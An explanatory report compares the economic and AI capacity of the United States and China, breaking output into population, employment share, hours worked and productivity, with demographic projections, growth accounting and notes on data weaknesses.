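# The Economic and AI Capacity of the United States and China: Population, Hours Worked and Productivity

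## How people, hours and productivity add up to national output

The United States and China have the two largest economies, and their companies build nearly all of the leading AI models. China has about 1.4 billion people, roughly four times the United States' 340 million, but the average Chinese worker produces much less in a year than the average American. Whether the larger population makes up for this depends on which of two common measures of national output is used. China's economy is now more than a third larger than the American one at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, but about a third smaller at market exchange rates.

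Economists usually measure output by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. They count only final goods to avoid double counting, since the price of a car already includes the steel in it. Adding up the value added by each firm or industry, which is its sales minus the inputs it bought from others, gives the same total. China's statisticians publish their headline figure on this basis. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *NSDP/SDDS for the People's Republic of China* (2026), a page of official economic data, lists GDP of 37.5 trillion yuan for the third quarter of 2026. Farming and other primary industries contributed 2.7 trillion, manufacturing, construction and other secondary industries 13.3 trillion, and services 21.5 trillion.

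Comparing China's output with that of the United States requires converting yuan into dollars, either at the market exchange rate, at which the currencies trade, or at purchasing power parity (PPP). The PPP rate is the one at which a sum of money buys the same basket of goods in both countries, and statisticians estimate it from price surveys. Rents, haircuts and many other things cost less in China, so the PPP rate gives Chinese output a higher dollar value. Statistics Times' *China GDP*, which republishes estimates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts China's GDP at PPP at 2.11 times its GDP at the market rate. American GDP is the same either way, because the unit in PPP tables, the "international dollar", is defined as having the purchasing power of a dollar in the United States.

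### The output identity

Whatever the currency, a country's output is the product of four numbers:

GDP = population × share employed × hours per worker × output per hour

Population means everyone, including children and pensioners. The share employed is the fraction of the population that has work, and hours per worker is the average for a year. Multiplying these three terms gives labour input, the total hours a country works in a year. Output per hour is GDP divided by labour input. "Labour productivity" can mean either output per hour or output per worker, which can differ a good deal because output per worker also depends on how long people work.

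The Conference Board, a business research organisation in New York, publishes figures on population, hours worked and productivity for most countries. According to its *Total Economy Database™ Summary Tables & Charts* (2025), the average American worker produced $98.3 of output an hour in 2024 and worked 1,796 hours, for a total of about $176,600 that year. About 49% of Americans were employed, so output per head was $85,780. Multiplying this by the population of 340 million gives a GDP of about $29.2 trillion.

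At PPP, the Conference Board puts China's productivity at 29% of the American level per worker and 22% per hour. Together, these figures imply that Chinese workers average about 1.3 times as many hours as American workers, or between 2,300 and 2,450 hours a year, allowing for rounding. The table below combines these percentages with a ratio of 4.4 Chinese workers to each American worker.

| 2024, at PPP | United States | China (approximate) | China as a multiple of the US |
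|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 340 million | 1.4 billion | 4.1 |
| Share employed | 49% | 52% | 1.07 |
| Hours per worker | 1,796 | 2,370 | 1.32 |
| Output per hour | $98.3 | $21.6 | 0.22 |
| GDP | $29.2 trillion | $37 trillion | 1.28 |

China is ahead of the United States in population, the share of people employed and hours per worker, but far behind in productivity. Its lead in hours contributes more than its lead in the share employed, and together they add about 40% to its advantage from population alone.

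The ranking of rich countries also depends on whether output is measured per hour, per worker or per head. German output per hour is 95% of the American level in the Conference Board's tables, but German workers average only 1,332 hours a year, so output per worker is 70%. A larger share of Germans than Americans have jobs, which raises output per head to 79%. Singapore's output per hour is 92% of the American level, but its workers average 2,263 hours a year, so its output per worker is 116%.

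The identity is true by definition, because the units cancel: people, times workers per person, times hours per worker, times dollars per hour, equals dollars. It does not explain what causes output to change, and a change in one factor can change the others. In 2020, when the pandemic closed restaurants and shops, total hours worked in the United States fell by 6.5% and output per hour rose by 4.7%. The average rose because many of the people who lost work had been in low-paid services, not because individual workers had become better at their jobs. The effect was larger in Brazil, where hours fell by 14.1% and output per hour rose by 12.6%. Much of that gain disappeared in 2021 as people went back to work.

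Output per hour thus depends on the whole economy, including its equipment and mix of industries, so it is a poor guide to how hard or how well any one person works. China's figure is low in good part because many of its workers have little capital and many still farm.

GDP equals the number of workers multiplied by output per worker, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. China's GDP grew by 5.0% in 2024, according to the Conference Board. Employment shrank by 0.8% while output per worker rose by 5.9%, so all of the growth came from productivity. The American economy grew by 2.8%, of which 0.6 percentage points came from more workers and 2.2 from higher output per worker.

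### The break-even condition

How low can productivity be before a larger workforce no longer makes up for it? Write L for the number of workers and q for output per worker. China has the larger economy when

L(China) × q(China) > L(US) × q(US)

Dividing both sides by L(China) and by q(US) gives

q(China) ÷ q(US) > L(US) ÷ L(China)

The left side is Chinese productivity relative to American productivity, and the right side is the inverse of China's labour advantage. The more populous country has the larger economy only if its relative productivity exceeds that inverse. Break-even productivity is the level at which the two sides are equal. For example, a country with twice the workers needs half the productivity to produce the same output.

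China has 4.4 workers for each American worker, so the two economies would be the same size if Chinese output per worker were 1 ÷ 4.4, or about 23%, of the American level. The Conference Board puts the actual figure at 29%. Multiplying 4.4 by 0.29 gives 1.28, so at PPP China's economy was about 28% larger than the American one in 2024.

The same test works with hours, provided that labour input and productivity are both measured that way. China's labour input is about 5.8 times the American total (4.4 times the workers × 1.32 times the hours per worker), so its break-even output per hour is about 17% of the American level. The actual figure is 22%, which multiplied by 5.8 again gives 1.28. Comparing hourly productivity of 22% with the per-worker threshold of 23% would wrongly suggest that the American economy was slightly larger, because it leaves out the extra hours that Chinese workers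 put in.

The figure of 4.4 Chinese workers for every American worker is approximate, but it can be roughly checked against GDP. Statistics Times lists the IMF's estimate of China's 2024 GDP at PPP as $38.2 trillion. The Conference Board puts China's output per worker at 29% of the US level, or about $51,200. Dividing GDP by that amount gives about 746 million Chinese workers. The United States had about 165 million, so the ratio is about 4.5 to one, or between 4.4 and 4.6 allowing for rounding in the 29%.

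None of this reverses the finding that China's economy is larger at PPP. With Chinese output per worker at 29% of the American level, the American economy would be larger only if China had fewer than 3.5 workers for each American worker. With the ratio at 4.4, true Chinese output per worker would have to be more than a fifth below the estimate. An error that large is possible because output per worker is hard to measure, but it would be a big one.

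### The conversion rate decides the ranking

At market exchange rates the result reverses, and the American economy is larger. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart of the IMF's October 2026 forecasts, shows 2026 GDP of $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China, or 66% of the American total. Because China has 4.4 times as many workers, its output per worker is about 15% of the American level, well short of the 23% it would need to match American GDP.

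Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026) gives the closest PPP comparison, using the IMF's slightly older October 2025 figures. It projects China's GDP in 2026 at $43.5 trillion and that of the United States at $31.8 trillion.

| GDP in 2026 | China | United States | China's GDP relative to the US | Output per worker relative to the US | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At PPP | $43.5 trillion | $31.8 trillion | 137% | 31% | 23% |
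| At market exchange rates | $21.55 trillion | $32.64 trillion | 66% | 15% | 23% |

The rows come from editions a year apart, but that explains little of the contrast between them. In the October 2025 edition alone, the United States leads by $11.2 trillion at market exchange rates and China leads by $11.7 trillion at PPP, according to Statistics Times. Both comparisons cover the same output in the same year.

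The table's PPP productivity figure is slightly higher than the Conference Board's 29%, mostly because it is for a later year. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, puts China's growth at 5.0% in 2025 and 4.4% in 2026, against 2.1% and 2.3% for the United States. Two years at those rates raise the size of China's economy relative to that of the United States by about 5%. The rest of the difference comes from starting from 4.5 Chinese workers per American worker instead of 4.4.

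The two economies would be equal in size if each yuan were valued at about 1.5 times its market value in dollars. The PPP rate values it at roughly twice its market value, so China's economy is larger by that measure. If the yuan rose by about half against the dollar, the two economies would also be equal at market rates, even with no increase in China's output of goods and services.

Market-rate totals therefore move with both currencies and production. The $32.64 trillion and $21.55 trillion figures come from the October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), which assumes that real effective exchange rates (a currency's value against those of its trading partners, adjusted for inflation) stay at their average for 31 July to 28 August 2026. A different month would have produced somewhat different dollar figures. Still, China's GDP relative to America's has changed little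 since the October 2025 edition, which put it at 65% for the same year, one point below the current figure.

The choice of conversion rate also changes both countries' shares of world output. The IMF put world output in 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market rates and $222.8 trillion at PPP. The PPP figure is higher because prices are low in most poorer countries, including China. The American share is about a quarter at market rates and about a seventh at PPP. China's share changes much less, from about 17% to just under 20%.

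### Total output, output per person and capacity in AI

Total output indicates how large a market is and how much a government could raise by taxing a given share of that output. It is a poor measure of how well people live. Statistics Times puts China's 2026 GDP per head at PPP at $31,023 and that of the United States at $92,883, so China has the larger economy at PPP but about a third as much output per person. Singapore's output per head is about twice that of the United States, but the United States is the bigger economic power.

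A country can have the larger GDP and still lack something that a particular field requires. In AI, the obvious candidate is compute, the processing capacity available to train and run AI models. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia.

The output identity has no separate term for compute. Servers count as capital, and whatever they add to GDP appears as higher output per hour. So far the national figures show only a modest effect. The Conference Board attributes 0.4 percentage points of American growth in 2024 and 0.3 points of Chinese growth to information technology of all kinds, most of it unrelated to AI.

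Money is easier to move between fields than chips or engineers, but the size of an AI budget depends on whether it is measured at market exchange rates or at PPP. If each country devoted 1% of its GDP to AI, China would have about $216 billion to spend at market rates and the United States about $326 billion. These are the relevant sums for buying chips abroad, provided that sellers are willing and permitted to supply them. PPP is a better guide for buildings, electricity and salaries at home, though a rough one, because their prices may not follow the national average. At PPP, the same 1% would be worth about $435 billion in China and $318 billion in the United States.

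## Population, employment and hours worked

China has about 4.1 times as many people as the United States, 4.4 times as many workers, and 5.8 times as many total hours worked. Most of the increase from 4.1 to 5.8 comes from longer hours per worker, where the Chinese data are weakest.

| Latest figures | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, 2025 | 1,405 million | 342 million | 4.1 |
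| Aged 15 to 64 | 968 million | 223 million | 4.3 |
| People employed | 725 million | 165 million | 4.4 |
| Hours per worker, 2024 | about 2,370 | 1,796 | 1.3 |
| Total hours a year | 1.7 trillion | 0.3 trillion | 5.8 |

China's population and employment figures are for the end of 2025 and come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The American population figure, for July 2025, comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). The American employment figure is for 2024 and comes from the Conference Board, which forecast no growth in 2025.

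The size of the working-age population depends on the definition. Chinese statisticians usually count ages 16 to 59, because men used to retire at 60, which gives 851 million people. International comparisons mostly use ages 15 to 64. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026) gives the numbers of people under 15 and over 64, and subtracting both from the total population leaves 968 million. Weinberg's essay *China has a major working-age population advantage through at least 2075*, which uses data from Our World in Data, gives 223 million for the United States.

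About 69% of Chinese people are between 15 and 64, compared with 65% of Americans, because China has proportionally fewer children and, for now, fewer old people. In both countries the number of workers is about three-quarters of the population in that age range, so the ratio of Chinese to American workers is about the same as the ratio of their working-age populations.

### Projections to 2100

The UN Population Division's 2024 projections, the most widely used, show China's population falling from 1,419 million in 2024 to 639 million in 2100, while the American population rises from 345 million to 421 million. China would then have only 1.5 people for every American. The Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow* (2024) reports the UN figure for China in 2100 as 633 million, which also gives a ratio of 1.5.

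*The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) lists the fertility rates from which these projections start: 1.02 children per woman in China and 1.57 in the United States in 2020–2025. Both rates are well below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable without migration. The UN still projects that the US population will grow because it assumes high and rising immigration and longer lives.

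The working-age population matters more for output, and China's lead in it shrinks more slowly at first. The table below uses the projections Weinberg took from Our World in Data, which start from a slightly higher Chinese figure than the 2025 survey. The last column gives break-even productivity, assuming the same share of people work in both countries.

| | China | United States | Ratio | Break-even output per worker |
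|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 15 to 64, now | 983 million | 223 million | 4.4 | 23% |
| Aged 15 to 64, 2050 | 745 million | 232 million | 3.2 | 31% |
| Aged 15 to 64, 2075 | 468 million | 235 million | 2.0 | 50% |
| Whole population, 2100 | 639 million | 421 million | 1.5 | 66% |

At PPP, Chinese output per worker was 29% of the American level in 2024, just short of the 31% that China would need in 2050. Demographic change therefore raises the required level only slightly above China's 2024 level by mid-century, but raises it quickly after that. The figure for 2100 is probably too low, because a larger share of Chinese people will be past working age by then.

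The UN updates its projections every two years, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), but in October 2026 the Population Division's website still presented the 2024 edition as its flagship. The U.S. Census Bureau expects a smaller U.S. population than the UN does. Its *U.S. Population Projected to Begin Declining in Second Half of Century* (2023) projects a peak of nearly 370 million in 2080 and a decline to 366 million by 2100. With that 2100 figure, China would have 1.7 people per American, compared with 1.5 under the UN's projections.

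Forecasts made in 2026 disagree about when U.S. population growth will end. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026), published in January, projects that growth will stop in 2056 at 364 million people, a count that includes some citizens living abroad. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056 (May 2026)* (2026) projects 371.5 million residents that year, with the population still growing by 0.08% a year. The Census Bureau issued new projections in November, and Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Population Estimates and Projections Through 2100* (2026) reports that the bureau still expects the population to decline eventually.

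Immigration accounts for most of the uncertainty about the future US population. The Census Bureau's 2023 scenarios for 2100 range from 226 million people with no immigration to 435 million with high immigration. The news report *Census Bureau projects US population decline if there's no immigration* also gives this spread of 209 million. Based on the UN's figure for China, China's population would be 2.8 times that of the United States under the no-immigration scenario and 1.5 times under the high-immigration one.

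### Chinese births and the retirement age

Chinese births have fallen sharply since the UN made its projections. Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026) lists the annual totals from China's health authorities: 10.62 million in 2021, 9.56 million in 2022, 9.02 million in 2023, 9.54 million in 2024 and 7.92 million in 2025. The small rise in 2024 coincided with the Year of the Dragon, which many Chinese parents consider a lucky year to have a child. In 2025 births fell by 17%, deaths reached 11.31 million, and the population shrank by 3.39 million, or 0.24%.

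Births in China in 2025 were about 15% below the five-year average. If the fertility rate for the five-year period was 1.02, it was probably about 0.9 in 2025, allowing for the falling number of women of childbearing age. The low 2025 figure may partly reflect births that parents brought forward into 2024. But if fertility stays near 0.9, China's population will fall faster than in the UN's main projection.

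The United States has about 3.6 million births a year, and China now has 2.2 times as many. Apart from migration, the ratio of new workers in the late 2040s should be roughly the same, which is half the present ratio of Chinese to American workers. Changes in the birth rate after 2026 will have almost no effect on either workforce before then.

The Chinese government has begun paying parents to have children. The Standard's *China's population drops for fourth year as fewer babies born* (2026) cites a Reuters estimate that measures to raise births, including a national child subsidy and full coverage of medical costs in pregnancy, could cost about 180 billion yuan in 2026. That is about 0.13% of China's GDP, and little compared with the cost of raising the nearly eight million children born each year.

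Later retirement can add workers much sooner. Until 2025 most Chinese men retired at 60, women in office jobs at 55 and women in manual jobs at 50. The government had set these ages in the 1950s, when life expectancy was far lower. In September 2024 the national legislature approved a gradual increase, starting in January 2025, that will raise the ages to 63 for men, 58 for women in office jobs and 55 for women in manual jobs by the end of 2039. The law also lets people retire up to three years early if they have paid into the pension system for long enough.

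The statistics bureau's age figures imply that about 100 million people in China are aged 60 to 64, or 20 million for each year of age. If the higher retirement age led every man to work three years longer and every woman three to five, the workforce would gain 60 to 80 million people. The real gain will be much smaller because many Chinese people already work past the official age, especially farmers, whose pensions are too small to live on, and others will choose to retire early. Even 80 million more workers would offset only a third of the projected fall of 238 million in the population aged 15 to 64 by 2050.

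### American immigration

Net immigration to the United States has dropped even more steeply than births have in China. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, 1.3 million more people moved to the country than left it in the year to June 2025, down from 2.7 million the year before. The bureau expected net immigration to fall to 321,000 in the year to July 2026 if trends continued. Births exceeded deaths by about 519,000 in the year to June 2025.

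Economists at two Washington think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute, estimate even lower migration. Brookings' *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows, 2025–2028* (2026) estimates that more people left the United States than entered it in 2025, and probably will again in 2026. *U.S. population could shrink this year for the first time* (Brown 2026) gives the range for 2026 as a net loss of 340,000 to 890,000 people from migration. At the midpoint of that range, the population would fall by about 115,000, its first decline in more than a century.

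Fewer arrivals explain most of the fall in net migration. *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans* (Gooding, 2026) cites the think tanks' estimate that arrivals fell from about 4.7 million in 2024 to 2.6 million in 2025, after the Trump administration restricted visas and asylum. Departures rose slightly, from 2.5 million to between 2.6 and 2.8 million.

Estimates of net immigration to the United States for 2025 are hard to reconcile. The Congressional Budget Office estimates plus 410,000 for the calendar year, while the think tanks estimate between minus 260,000 and minus 70,000. The Census Bureau's estimate of 1.3 million is higher partly because it includes the second half of 2024, before the restrictions. No agency counts departures well, so it remains unclear whether net immigration was positive or negative.

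A few hundred thousand people in one year do not noticeably change the population comparison with China. In the think tanks' low scenario, the United States would lose about 700,000 people a year in 2027 and 2028, or 0.2% of its population. China's population is shrinking at about the same rate, so it would remain about 4.1 times that of the United States.

The effect on the workforce is larger, because most migrants are of working age. According to Gooding, the economy needed up to 243,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment steady in early 2025, but needs only about 25,000 in 2026. These rates correspond to annual employment growth of about 1.8% and 0.2%.

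Low immigration would considerably affect the size of the US population if it lasted for decades. The Congressional Budget Office assumes a return to an average of 1.2 million net arrivals a year from 2037 to 2056, which would add 24 million people, not counting their children. Without immigration, it expects the population to begin shrinking in 2030, when deaths overtake births. The UN's projection of 421 million assumes high immigration for the rest of the century, and Benzell and colleagues think the UN may well lower this assumption in its next edition.

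### How many hours people work

The estimate that the average Chinese worker works 2,370 hours a year, about 32% more than the average American, is inferred from two rounded percentages in the Conference Board's tables, so it needs checking against other sources.

China's statistics bureau publishes average weekly hours for employees of enterprises, which were about 49 in 2023 and 2024. At that rate, a worker reaches 2,370 hours in a little over 48 weeks, which is plausible in a country with 13 public holidays a year and one to three weeks of annual leave for most employees. However, the close match is partly coincidence, because the official average leaves out farmers, the self-employed and government office staff.

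The Penn World Table, a database of national accounts maintained by economists at the University of Groningen and the University of California, Davis, gives a lower figure. In version 10, Chinese workers averaged about 2,170 hours a year in the late 2010s and Americans about 1,765, a difference of 23%. This is only a partial check, because the compilers use the Conference Board's data for many countries.

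If the difference in hours were 23%, China's labour input would be 5.4 times the American total instead of 5.8 times, and its output per hour would be about 24% of the American level instead of 22%. China's GDP would be the same, because economists estimate it from what firms and households produce and spend. They then divide GDP by hours to get output per hour, so overestimating hours means underestimating output per hour by the same factor. The same applies to the number of workers and output per worker.

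Chinese workers clearly work more hours than Americans, and a reasonable range for the difference is 20% to 40%. Americans average about 35 hours a week over the whole year, including holidays and part-time work, and all of these sources give a much higher figure for China.

### The "996" schedule

A "996" schedule means working from 9am to 9pm, six days a week, which is 72 hours, or a little over 60 after meal breaks. The term became widely known in 2019, when Chinese programmers started a protest page on the code-sharing site GitHub and listed technology companies that expected such hours.

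The 996 schedule breaks Chinese law, which sets an eight-hour day and limits overtime to 36 hours a month. In August 2021 the Supreme People's Court and the labour ministry published model cases that confirmed this. In one, a delivery company had dismissed a worker who refused to work the schedule, and the arbitrators ordered it to pay compensation. Enforcement has been uneven, and the official average working week rose from about 46 hours in the late 2010s to 49 in 2023.

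No official series shows how many people work 996, but the average week of 49 hours suggests that only a minority do. If about 18% of employees worked 72 hours a week and the rest worked 44, the average would be 49. The true share is probably lower, because factories and restaurants commonly run weeks of 50 to 60 hours, which also raise the average. *Wired* reported in 2025 that some AI start-ups in the United States had also adopted the schedule.

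Very long hours may add little output. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015), John Pencavel studied records of British munitions workers in the First World War, most of them women on piece rates. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each further hour added less, and workers produced little more in a 70-hour week than in a 56-hour week. Output also suffered when they had no Sunday off, because their tiredness carried over.

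Marion Collewet and Jan Sauermann found a milder effect in *Working Hours and Productivity* (2017), a study of a call centre in the Netherlands. When agents worked 1% more hours, they handled only about 0.9% more calls, because each call took slightly longer. Many of these agents worked part-time, so extreme hours did not cause the drop in productivity.

If the Dutch result held across whole economies, working 32% more hours would lower output per hour by about 3%. That would explain almost none of the gap between China and the United States, since China's output per hour is 22% of the American level. The British result suggests a larger loss for people on 996 schedules, but the average Chinese week is right at the point where Pencavel found output beginning to flatten. For most of the workforce, the longer hours probably add output nearly in proportion.

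Neither study covers work like AI research, where output is hard to count and a mistake can lose more than an extra hour of work gains. A Chinese laboratory working 72-hour weeks may not get 80% more done than one working 40-hour weeks.

### Weak points in the counts

The most serious challenge to China's population figure comes from Yi Fuxian, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who has argued for years that officials overstate it. He put the 2020 population at about 1.28 billion, while the census counted 1.41 billion. He argues that recorded births and vaccinations seem too low for the official number of children, and that local governments have an incentive to report more residents because funding for schools and other services depends on headcount.

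The National Bureau of Statistics of China found a small error in the other direction when it checked its 2025 survey of 20.5 million people. Staff went back to look for people the survey had missed and found a net undercount of 0.72%, so the bureau added about 10 million people to reach its total of 1,405 million. The UN's figure for 2024 is within 1% of the official one, but this is weak support because the UN relies largely on Chinese data.

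Migration makes the population hard to count. The survey found 358 million people living away from where they are officially registered, excluding those who had moved only within their own city, and enumerators can miss such people or count them twice. An error of 1% or 2% is plausible, but an error of 130 million would require censuses, school rolls and birth records to have consistently overstated the population for years.

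If Yi is right, China has about 3.7 people for every American instead of 4.1. Its GDP would not change, but its output per person would be about 10% higher than the official figure. Projections would change more, because the missing people would mostly be children and young adults, so the workforce would shrink sooner than the UN expects.

Employment is harder to measure than population. China's surveys, like those of most countries, count people as employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week. This low threshold matters more in China because about 250 million of its 725 million workers live in the countryside, where farm work is seasonal and many people also do odd jobs. A farmer who is busy mainly at planting and harvest counts as one worker, the same as a full-time engineer.

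Rural residents also move in and out of other kinds of work. The National Bureau of Statistics of China counts 301 million migrant workers, people from rural households with jobs outside farming, of whom 180 million have left their home areas. Many work in construction, delivery or small workshops without a formal contract, and employers keep poor records of their hours. Rural workers make up a third of all workers, so if they work 300 fewer hours a year than the compilers assume, the estimated national average is about 100 hours too high.

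Another problem with the Conference Board's hours series is that it shows average hours in China changing by exactly 0.0% in both 2024 and 2025, although they had changed every year from 2020 to 2023. The most likely explanation is that the Conference Board had no new data and carried its last estimate forward, as it seems to have done for India. The series also shows average hours about 1% lower in 2024 than in 2019, while the official figure for enterprise employees' weekly hours rose. The two measures cover different groups of workers, but a rise in hours among city employees should have had some visible effect on the national average.

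Estimates of short-term changes in Chinese hourly productivity are unreliable because they can depend on assumptions about hours worked. The Conference Board estimates that output per worker and output per hour both grew 5.9% in 2024, but the two figures match only because it assumed no change in hours per worker. If the average worker put in 1% more hours that year, output per hour grew by about 4.9%.

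## Why output per worker differs and how fast the gap is closing

The average Chinese worker produces 29% as much as the average American worker at PPP. More than half of this gap comes from lower total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output not explained by measured labour and capital. Roughly 30% comes from having less capital per worker and 15% from less schooling. From 2020 to 2024, output per worker grew about 3.7 percentage points a year faster in China than in the United States. At that pace China would halve the gap in about 22 years, but its lead in growth has shrunk by nearly half since the 2010s.

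### Capital, skills and TFP

Economists usually break down output per worker with the Cobb-Douglas production function:

q = A × k^α × h^(1−α)

Here q is output per worker, and k is capital per worker, including machines, buildings, roads and software. Skills per worker, h, is an index that statisticians estimate from years of schooling and the higher earnings of more educated people. A is TFP. The exponent α is the weight on capital, which economists usually set equal to the share of national income going to owners of capital, about 0.4 in both countries. At that value, 10% more capital per worker raises output per worker by about 4%, and 10% more skill raises it by about 6%. Each equal addition of capital per worker raises output by less than the one before.

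Economists cannot observe A directly, so they calculate it as what is left after accounting for capital and skills. This residual covers technology, management and how well an economy matches workers and money to firms. The Economist's *Xi Jinping's focus on total factor productivity reshapes China economy* cites economist Arnold Harberger's example of a clothing manufacturer whose seamstresses produced 20% more when he played background music. The residual also contains measurement errors, as the OECD points out.

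The table below applies the formula to China and the United States in 2024. The result is approximate because two inputs, the skills index and capital per dollar of output, use 2019 data from version 10 of the Penn World Table. The skills index was about 2.7 for China and 3.75 for the United States, and China had about 1.4 times as much capital per dollar of output. With China's output per worker at 29% of the American level, that ratio implies that its capital per worker is about 40% of the American level.

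| | China relative to the US | Effect on output per worker | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per worker | 40% | × 0.69 | 30% |
| Skills per worker | 72% | × 0.82 | 16% |
| TFP | 51% | × 0.51 | 54% |
| Output per worker | 29% | × 0.29 | 100% |

The shares in the last column use logarithms because the three effects multiply. If Chinese workers had as much capital as American workers, their output would rise from 29% to about 42% of the American level. If they also had American levels of schooling, it would rise to 51%. TFP accounts for the rest of the gap.

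The capital estimate is the weakest of these numbers. If Chinese capital per worker were 30% of the American level, TFP would account for 45% of the gap, and if it were 50%, TFP would account for 62%. Long hours also raise Chinese output per worker. Measured per hour, Chinese TFP is only about 43% of the American level. This is consistent with the Penn World Table's own estimates. They never exceed half the American level in the chart in *China: A shift-share analysis of productivity growth* (Xia, 2026), a study for the Spanish bank BBVA.

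Some economists would give TFP an even larger role. Better technology or management makes new machines more profitable, so firms buy more of them. Part of the shortage of capital is therefore a result of low TFP. Robert Hall and Charles Jones allowed for this in a 1999 comparison of countries by measuring capital relative to output instead of per worker. China has more capital per dollar of output than the United States, so by their method a lack of capital explains none of the gap. TFP explains about 90% of it and skills about 25%. These shares add up to more than 100% because China's higher ratio of capital to output partly offsets them.

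China's TFP is low partly because many firms use older technology than their American competitors, and partly because state-owned banks have long favoured state-owned firms over more productive private ones. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated in 2009 that Chinese manufacturing would raise its TFP by 30% to 50% if it distributed capital and labour among factories as efficiently as American manufacturing does. Their data ended in 2005, so the potential gain may be different now.

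The skills gap will narrow as older workers retire. Many Chinese people in their fifties left school at 15 or earlier, while about 60% of young people go on to some form of higher education. But the gap will take decades to narrow, because each year's graduates replace only a small part of the workforce.

### Workers leaving farming

Farming, forestry and fishing employ about 22% of Chinese workers, compared with less than 2% of American workers. These industries produce about 7% of China's GDP, so their output per worker is about 32% of the national average (7 ÷ 22), while output per worker in the rest of the economy is about 119% (93 ÷ 78). Moving 1% of China's workforce from these industries to jobs with average output in the rest of the economy would therefore raise national output per worker by about 0.87%, even if no job became more productive.

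If China's farm share fell to 2%, output per worker would rise by about 17%, from 29% to 34% of the American level. That estimate is probably too high, because farm workers tend to be older and less educated and work fewer hours on their farms. Douglas Gollin, David Lagakos and Michael Waugh found in 2014 that adjusting for hours and schooling roughly halved the gap between farm and non-farm productivity in developing countries. If leaving farming only doubled a Chinese worker's output, the total gain would be about 6%.

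Excluding farming, China's output per worker would still be only about 35% of the American average, so most of the gap lies outside farming.

Xia measured how much of China's productivity growth came from such moves, using economic censuses from 2013, 2018 and 2023 and dividing the economy into 18 sectors. The method, called shift-share analysis, splits the growth of average output per worker into three parts:

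Δq ÷ q = Σ sᵢΔqᵢ ÷ q + Σ qᵢΔsᵢ ÷ q + Σ ΔqᵢΔsᵢ ÷ q

Here sᵢ is sector i's share of workers, qᵢ is its output per worker, q is the national average, and Δ means the change over the period. The first sum is growth within sectors, with workers staying where they were. The second, the shift effect, is the gain from workers moving to sectors that were already more productive. The third, the cross effect, is negative when workers leave sectors whose productivity is rising, such as farming.

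| Contribution to growth in output per worker | 2013–18 | 2018–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Within sectors | 47.4 points | 42.6 points |
| Shift effect | 2.3 points | 1.7 points |
| Cross effect | −5.2 points | −0.5 points |
| Total growth | 44.5% | 43.8% |

Nearly all of the growth came from within sectors. In the earlier period the shift effect was small partly because workers were also leaving manufacturing, where output per worker is above average. A study of 2002–2011 by Molnar and Chalaux also found that most growth came from within sectors. With only 18 sectors, however, growth within a sector includes gains from workers moving between very different industries. For example, a worker who leaves a failing textile mill for an electric-car plant stays in manufacturing.

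Manufacturing's contribution to growth within sectors fell from 17.4 points to 8.5. Productivity growth slowed in 21 of 31 manufacturing industries, including steel, cement, textiles and food processing. China's very competitive makers of electric cars, batteries and solar panels are therefore not typical of its factories. Services offset much of the decline. The contribution of software and IT rose from 1.1 to 2.0 points, and that of wholesale and retail trade rose from 0.8 to 1.7.

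Xia concludes that productivity growth barely slowed between the two periods, but the second total of 43.8% over five years, or about 7.5% a year, looks too high. The Conference Board's annual rates compound to only about 32%, even if growth in 2019 matched the high average for 2011–19. Xia describes the figures as adjusted for inflation, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Xia's finding that shifts between sectors matter little is more reliable, because it depends mainly on where people work and how sectors compare.

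### What drove growth in 2024

Growth accounting applies the production function to changes over time. GDP growth equals the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income, plus the growth of TFP. The Conference Board separates labour into hours and quality (skills), and capital into information technology and all other capital.

| Percentage points a year | China 2000–07 | China 2011–19 | China 2024 | US 2011–19 | US 2024 |
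|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Labour quality | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Non-IT capital | 6.3 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| IT capital | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| GDP growth | 10.0 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. China's growth in 2024 is 4.9% here instead of 5.0% because the Conference Board uses logarithms to calculate growth in this table.

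Capital of both kinds accounted for about 70% of China's growth in 2024 and a third of America's. China's growth has slowed mainly because capital now adds 3.5 percentage points a year, down from 7.2 in 2000–07. Total factor productivity grew only 0.4 percentage points faster in China than in the United States in 2024. From 2020 to 2024 it grew by an average of about 0.9% a year in China and 0.8% in the United States, so nearly all of China's catch-up in those years came from adding capital.

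Other estimates of Chinese TFP growth are much higher. FRED's *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for China*, which republishes data from version 11 of the Penn World Table, shows that TFP rose 25% from 2013 to 2023, or about 2.3% a year. Version 10 showed that TFP shrank between 2009 and 2019. According to The Economist, the compilers changed little except their source for Chinese GDP, switching from an independent estimate to the official figures.

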